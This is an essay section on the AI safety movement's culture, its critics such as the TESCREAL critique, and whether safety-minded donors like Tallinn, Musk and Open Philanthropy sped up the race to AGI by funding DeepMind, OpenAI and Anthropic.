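Two studies published in 2024 in the online journal First Monday have shaped much of the academic discussion. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these activities reinforce one another. A computer science student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*,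 find the forums, take a job at an AI company because of what people say on them, and then help spread the same ideas. Donors paid for many of these activities.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning the researchers observed how the group behaves. It uses the study to describe a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, has a large influence on policy for its size, and risks having everyone think alike. The paper proposes a code of conduct that would make researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims.

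The study is more useful for understanding the 2020s than for understanding the early donations, which a few individuals made before most of the career programmes and prizes existed. The way an idea spreads also doesn't show whether it is true, since people may repeat an argument because it is a good one.

Taillandier and colleagues had evidence from closer to the events. Between 2016 and 2021, Taillandier carried out 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, transhumanism and existential risk research, in the San Francisco Bay Area and three English cities. Fifteen more interviews on AI safety followed. The team compared AI safety with two other fields that effective altruists fund, neglected tropical diseases and lab-grown meat.

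They found that a movement known for measuring results relied largely on intuition about AI. One graduate student said the arguments about AI safety had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He was eventually persuaded by population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with questions such as how much the lives of possible future people matter. A computer science professor said he would lose his funding if he worked on AI safety. The interviews are better evidence than the paper's account of the money, which includes $211 million from Open Philanthropy for Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre. That figure is probably wrong, since the two main grants came to about $17 million.

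The other First Monday study is a harsher critique by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously). According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who paid whom, and histories of eugenics. They concluded that the push for AGI descends from 20th-century eugenics by way of transhumanism and retains much of the same prejudice. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute, accuses the movement of using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

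They also argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is meant to do everything. Engineers test a product against the jobs it is meant to do, and nobody can list all the jobs of such a system. This argument doesn't depend on this history, and it applies to a lab with safety-minded investors as much as to any other.

Their account of the donors is weaker. They group Thiel, Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin and Bankman-Fried with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who strongly opposes slowing AI down, and say such billionaires have given the movement tens of billions of dollars. Campos and Schiff count $330 million in grants on AI risk up to 2023 from Open Philanthropy, the field's main grantmaker, so most of the tens of billions must have gone to companies or other causes.

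In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply sympathetic to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that people as far apart as Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some assumptions. Both think AI will greatly shape the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is. The donors' history mostly supports Brennan, since a label that covers both Thiel and Yudkowsky can't explain why Thiel now lectures against Yudkowsky.

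*Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on both First Monday studies, objects that AI companies design their own safety frameworks without consulting the communities they affect. The public also had no part in the safeguards the donors sought, which were private arrangements between rich people and the organisations they paid. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines the separation between researchers who study catastrophic risks and those who study harms such as discrimination, and notes that effective altruism has strongly influenced the first group.

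People inside the field have made some of the same criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what mistakes the community had made, and their answers included insularity and a lack of independent thought. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field escaped some of academia's problems by working outside universities, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

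### Why the safeguards were weak

The Future of Life Institute kept to Musk's conditions because it was new and had few other ways to pay for a grant competition. Donors' bargaining power depends on how much of the budget they provide and how easily the recipient could replace them. As the labs grew, their donors provided a smaller share of the budget and became easier to replace.

In 2017 the staff and computing power OpenAI wanted would have cost about $34 million a year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered 29 percent of that, so OpenAI had good reason to keep Open Philanthropy satisfied. In 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion, a thousand times Open Philanthropy's yearly payment. Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million in total. The company now owes about $70.7 billion within a year under its contracts, which averages $124 million about every 15 hours.

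A donor also loses most of his bargaining power once he has paid. In the United States, the state attorney general usually enforces a charity's purposes, and a donor who wants to enforce them himself is in a much stronger position if the terms of the gift give him that right. Musk had only emails and a general understanding. He lost in court because he sued too late.

Shareholders keep some legal rights, but their stakes shrink unless they keep buying shares. If Forbes's estimates are right, Tallinn started with about 7 percent of Anthropic. Maintaining that stake in the November 2026 share sale alone would have cost him more than $5 billion, over 100 times what he gave away in 2024, and the founders could still have outvoted him.

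Tallinn's policy of displacing other investors also limited what he could demand, because a lab with another offer loses little if he withdraws. Anthropic's founders apparently preferred him to a venture capitalist. This gave him some influence, and he got the director he wanted, but he probably could not have insisted on a condition that seriously disadvantaged them.

A director's vote doesn't shrink when a company raises more money, so a board seat outlasts the bargaining power that secured it. Toner could still vote to dismiss Altman in 2023, when Open Philanthropy's grant was tiny beside OpenAI's other funding. But by then the company depended on Microsoft's money and on employees who could leave for Microsoft together, so the directors couldn't make his removal last.

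Even a donor with real power would have found it hard to know when to use it. Campos and Schiff list what someone would need to know to judge whether a lab is doing more good than harm, including its leaders' true intentions, how much its staff care about the risks, and which technical advances will turn out to be dangerous. A donor trying to prevent human extinction has no equivalent of the carbon dioxide or water quality measurements that environmental campaigners can take every year, so a lab can always say that its caution is working.

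A controlling stake would have solved some of these problems, but it could also have given one donor too much power over AGI. When Musk asked for control of OpenAI in 2017, Brockman and Sutskever refused because it could have made him an AGI dictator, which is what he feared Hassabis would become. By 2023, Tallinn was instead asking governments to limit computing power, a rule that would apply to a lab regardless of who owned it.

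## Whether the money sped up the race to AGI

The most serious charge against these donors is that they helped bring about what they feared. Landau-Taylor made this charge in January 2025, comparing people who feared AGI to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and got coal plants instead. In his account, worried donors helped fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Puerto Rico conference helped inspire OpenAI. From 2015 to 2022, leading effective altruists also openly supported a recruiting network that supplied the labs with many of their best researchers.

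Landau-Taylor thinks all this was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether warning people about AGI might inspire them to build it. Both already knew the argument and thought this could well happen, but neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm. His own prediction was partly wrong, because he had imagined a contest between countries, like the Space Race, rather than competition between American companies.

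Sam Altman had said something similar in a tweet on 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, "helped deepmind get funded" when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was at least partly taunting a critic, but he knew first-hand why OpenAI began.

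The philosopher Émile P. Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL critique, makes the strongest claim. Torres argues in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that without the people who feared AGI, there would probably be no race to build it.

These critics conflate two claims, that the donors' money sped up AI and that the ideas the donors supported did. Yudkowsky had no fortune to invest, so Altman's remark is mostly about ideas and introductions.

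### How much of the money was theirs

| Source of money | Amount | Total it was part of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel, to DeepMind | £1.4 million | About £2 million in the first round | 70% |
| Musk, to OpenAI | Up to $45 million | About $135 million given to the nonprofit | Up to 33% |
| Open Philanthropy, to OpenAI | $30 million | The same $135 million | 22% |
| Tallinn, to Anthropic | About $60 million | $704 million in the first two rounds | 9% |
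| FTX, to Anthropic | $500 million | The same $704 million | 71% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Salon gives Thiel's investment in DeepMind as $1.85 million, which would make his share a little under 60 percent. It also reports that Tallinn invested $25 million in Anthropic's first round, or 20 percent of the $124 million. Forbes's estimates imply about $45 million, or 36 percent. On either figure, 9 percent greatly understates Tallinn's importance to Anthropic in 2021.

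People who said they were worried about AGI paid for most of the early work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk and Open Philanthropy together supplied up to 56 percent of the donations to OpenAI. Tallinn and FTX supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's first $704 million, not counting Dustin Moskovitz, whose investment is not public.

The early donors paid for very little of the later work. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was about 74 times all the donations the nonprofit had received. Other investors paid for the largest systems, so if the early money sped up AI, it did so mainly by letting the companies start sooner and hire good people.

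### What would have happened without it

How much an investor sped up a company depends on what would have happened if he had refused to invest, which can't be determined from his share of the funding round. If another investor was ready to pay the same amount the next day, even someone who supplied 70 percent of the money made almost no difference to the company's speed. An investor who supplied 5 percent might have made a large difference if everyone else was waiting to see what he did.

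Measuring the effect would require knowing who else was willing to invest, how much, how soon and on what terms, and whether other laboratories would have made the same discoveries at about the same time. Nobody has this information for all three companies, but there is some evidence about each.

Thiel's investment in DeepMind was probably the hardest to replace, since Hassabis had nobody else to turn to in 2010. Without Founders Fund, DeepMind might have started years later or not at all. But Thiel wanted AGI to arrive sooner, so the investment had the effect he wanted. Tallinn and Musk, who bought shares partly out of fear, invested later.

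It is less clear that DeepMind sped up AI as a whole. These donors did not contribute to the Toronto network of 2012 or Google's transformer. DeepMind's largest effect on the race may have been to frighten Musk and Altman into starting a competitor, OpenAI.

When Musk, one of OpenAI's main donors, ended his direct donations in 2017, Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs, and the laboratory carried on. So at least some of Musk's money was replaceable by then. But this is weak evidence that it was replaceable in 2015, when his promise to cover whatever others didn't give helped OpenAI recruit its first researchers.

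The effect of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is harder to judge. Without it, OpenAI would have needed another $10 million a year from 2017 to 2020. Greg Brockman had found that rich people were much keener to invest in OpenAI than to donate to it, so OpenAI would most likely have responded to a shortage by setting up a for-profit company earlier. The grant may therefore have kept OpenAI a nonprofit for slightly longer, and could even have delayed the investments that later made it so powerful. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that the grant sped up the race in proportion to its size.

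Google merged its two main AI laboratories within five months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022, which is the best evidence that any of these companies made the others hurry. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer by then, but OpenAI might never have reached that point without its founding donors.

### When displacement works

Tallinn answers the charge by saying he displaced an investor who cared less about safety. ERR News reported that friends and colleagues told the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that he still held this view.

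An investor adds what he puts into a company, minus what others would have put in instead, plus what his involvement attracts. If Tallinn invested $45 million and venture capital firms would otherwise have provided $40 million of it, he would have added $5 million. If his name also persuaded others to invest $20 million that they otherwise wouldn't have, he would have added $25 million. His investment would add nothing only if others would have provided the full amount and his name attracted nobody.

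The defence that someone else would have invested the money anyway works only for shares. A company in a funding round sells a limited number of them, so one buyer can crowd out another. A charity can accept every gift, and a donor who gives it $30 million normally makes it $30 million richer. Open Philanthropy therefore couldn't use this defence for its grant to OpenAI, and instead justified the grant by the influence it expected to gain.

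Even if an investment in Anthropic fully displaces a venture capital firm's, it may add money to the industry. The firm still has its $45 million and may spend it on shares in a competitor. Tallinn's argument covers only the money Anthropic received, but the total going to all the companies matters more to someone worried about a race.

Tallinn asked Dario Amodei to look for competing offers first, but neither Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* nor the other published accounts name a fund that made one or give the amount offered.

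The evidence on the other side is fairly strong. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*, published shortly before Anthropic went public, reports that venture capital firms passed on the company for years because they disliked its unusual structure and thought it cared too much about safety and too little about sales. No venture firm owned more than 2 percent of Anthropic by then, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic told investors that it wanted to keep each of them below that level so that none had too much control.

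Both accounts could be true, since a few firms may have made offers in early 2021 while most stayed away. One or two offers would have been enough to replace Tallinn's own investment, though perhaps not the whole $124 million. But if most firms were refusing to invest, the policy was riskier than Tallinn makes it sound. He knew more about the round than most of his critics do, but he also has an obvious motive for believing that Anthropic would have found the money anyway.

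FTX's $500 million would have been harder to replace. It came in 2022, when venture firms were still wary, according to Newcomer. Google and Spark Capital had both invested by May 2023, so without FTX, Anthropic might have spent about a year with far less money for computing. That would have been a significant delay for a company trying to catch OpenAI, but a short one compared with the decade since DeepMind began.

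### What a respected name is worth

Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic, recalled on LessWrong that the company had invited a number of rationalists and effective altruists to buy shares. He suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement as well as their money. He doubted a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted people who worried about AI to hold it to account, because small investors like him would have owned their shares through a separate entity whose manager cast all the votes.

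A commenter in the same discussion told him that he could have invested and criticised the company in public, and that his investment would have changed nothing because it would have been trivial beside Anthropic's other funding. Another commenter disagreed on almost every point, writing that early investors are harder to replace than later ones and that most of Anthropic's first staff joined because people concerned with safety seemed to approve of it. The second commenter added that companies tend to leave investors who criticise them out of the next funding round, and that investors have a growing financial reason to keep quiet.

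The claim about staff is plausible. Salon quotes a New York Times report that many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists. Tallinn concedes only that investors like him may have helped with recruitment. But in 2021 Anthropic was a small group of researchers with a plan, and a worried engineer would not have taken $45 million from a venture firm as a sign that it was all right to work there.

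The case for displacement is weakest on reputation. Tallinn could ask Amodei to find another investor with as much money, but not one with the same reputation, because the argument assumes that the other investor would care less.

### Whether the ideas mattered more

Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind began well before anyone invested in it. Shane Legg took part in SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001. According to Salon, the list's own description of its subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel. His essays also persuaded Tallinn.

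Thiel gave the Singularity Institute about $250,000 around the time of the 2010 Summit, and DeepMind found its first investor through the institute. If the donors sped up AI, some of their gifts to safety organisations may have done so for less money than their investments did.

But DeepMind's founders were already interested in AI, so Yudkowsky didn't give them the idea of building AGI. He also influenced OpenAI less directly than Altman's tweet implies, since its founding emails focus on Google and Hassabis. Torres goes too far in claiming that there would otherwise be no race, because that leaves out falling hardware costs, the success of neural networks and Google's own research.

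One LessWrong commenter made a more careful version of the charge, arguing that the safety community played a much larger part in founding AGI companies than its size would suggest. Until recently, the commenter said, few machine learning researchers thought seriously about AGI, and those who did had often come across the idea through people worried about safety. Now that nearly everyone in the field talks about AGI, the commenter expected each new convert to speed up the race much less.

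Another commenter thought this was too comforting. They argued that most researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become respectable, whereas people who work out for themselves where AI is heading show everyone else. Their example was Anthropic, whose staff took self-improving AI seriously and caught up with DeepMind and OpenAI from far behind. If that is right, careful thinking about the danger can speed up AI even without any investment.

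### Better these labs than others

The donors' defenders say that someone would have built powerful AI anyway, and that it matters who gets there first. One wrote on LessWrong that ten years earlier they had expected AGI to come from the finance industry, or from "blind mercenary orgs like Google, Microsoft, or Facebook AI". To that writer, having DeepMind and OpenAI in the lead looked like a clear success by comparison. But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft. The founders who worried about AI gained more prominent positions inside the system they were supposed to be an alternative to, and it remains unclear how much their presence there is worth.

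Anthropic's defenders have a stronger case, because the company is still under its own control. One of them argued on LessWrong that critics should compare Anthropic with OpenAI, since AI would exist even if Anthropic didn't. This person doubted that without Anthropic the field would have as much safety testing, as many experiments on deliberately flawed models, or as much money on the way as Anthropic's staff are expected to give.

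A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum compared Anthropic to a tax. The writer argued that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put its billions into an AI company that didn't care about alignment, whereas now part of that money pays for safety work. The writer's very rough guess was that the tax is 50 percent. The writer added that Anthropic would look worse, perhaps far worse, if effective altruists had supplied all its money, because they could have spent it on something better.

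The argument is sensible, but the 50 percent isn't based on any financial accounts, and much of Anthropic's spending goes on computing for models it sells. The argument also assumes that Amazon would have spent the same total on AI without Anthropic. If Anthropic's models persuaded Amazon and its competitors to spend more, some of the money was new and the tax offset only part of the damage. Another Forum author complained that the company had moved from internal research towards selling its models to Amazon and the military.

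People who think AI is dangerous mostly want more time, but Landau-Taylor argued that American institutions are getting worse, so a delay could leave a less competent government in charge when AGI arrives. Several LessWrong readers replied that he had misunderstood the aim, which is to allow more time for technical research on controlling AI. They said this research builds up even if governments decline. Anyone who thinks the research is working therefore has reason to oppose acceleration, though one reader was pessimistic about what even a hundred more years of research would achieve.

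A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted most of the charge, and thought the movement had achieved "the exact opposite" of its goals by setting off an arms race. The commenter still thought slowing down would help, because dangerous AI would probably do smaller kinds of damage first, and people would have time to learn from them.

### What the participants say now

Yudkowsky regretted OpenAI's founding from the beginning. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted news feature, reports him saying on a podcast that he cried alone at night after it happened and thought, "We will not rise above." He was despairing over other people's choices, but Landau-Taylor writes that some leaders of the movement have since said they regret their own part in launching the labs. Holden Karnofsky, however, was still defending the decision to found OpenAI in 2023, though he called the question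 highly debatable.

Tallinn's view has changed the most, although his investment policy hasn't. In 2023, he told Semafor that his original plan had failed, then explained why in a Newsweek essay, *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity*. He wrote that he had invested to be "a voice of concern from the inside". He always found sympathetic people in the companies, but they could only do so much once they worked there. His best example of success was the promise of an ethics board at DeepMind, which he had helped to discuss before the sale to Google, but he said it ultimately failed.

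When someone later asked him on LessWrong whether the safety work he supported at AI companies had made up for the extra competition, he didn't claim that it had. He agreed that it is often hard to tell even whether a payment does more good than harm, and said his grant advisers keep coming back to the problem. He also said that venture capitalists find this especially hard to accept about AI, because they almost never have to ask whether an ordinary startup will leave the world worse off. He couldn't remember worrying about this with any company outside AI.

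Tallinn's colleagues still disagree with others in the field about whether to take part in the race. Rauno Miljand, who manages Tallinn's investment firm, told the Wall Street Journal that good engineers who understand the risk can either run for shelter and spend their time with loved ones or try to improve humanity's odds. ERR News notes that many safety researchers prefer a third option, supporting independent research without contributing to the race.

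By December 2026 Tallinn wanted to stop the race. He told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years unless someone acted, and called for a moratorium on training new AI models, though people could keep using existing ones, according to HotNews.ro's *Avertisment al unuia dintre principalii investitori ai companiei Anthropic*. Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier. Ámbito reports that some holders of more than 0.5 percent of the company, possibly including Tallinn, can't sell all their shares for up to a year. If his forecast is right, he will have only a few years to spend the proceeds on safety.
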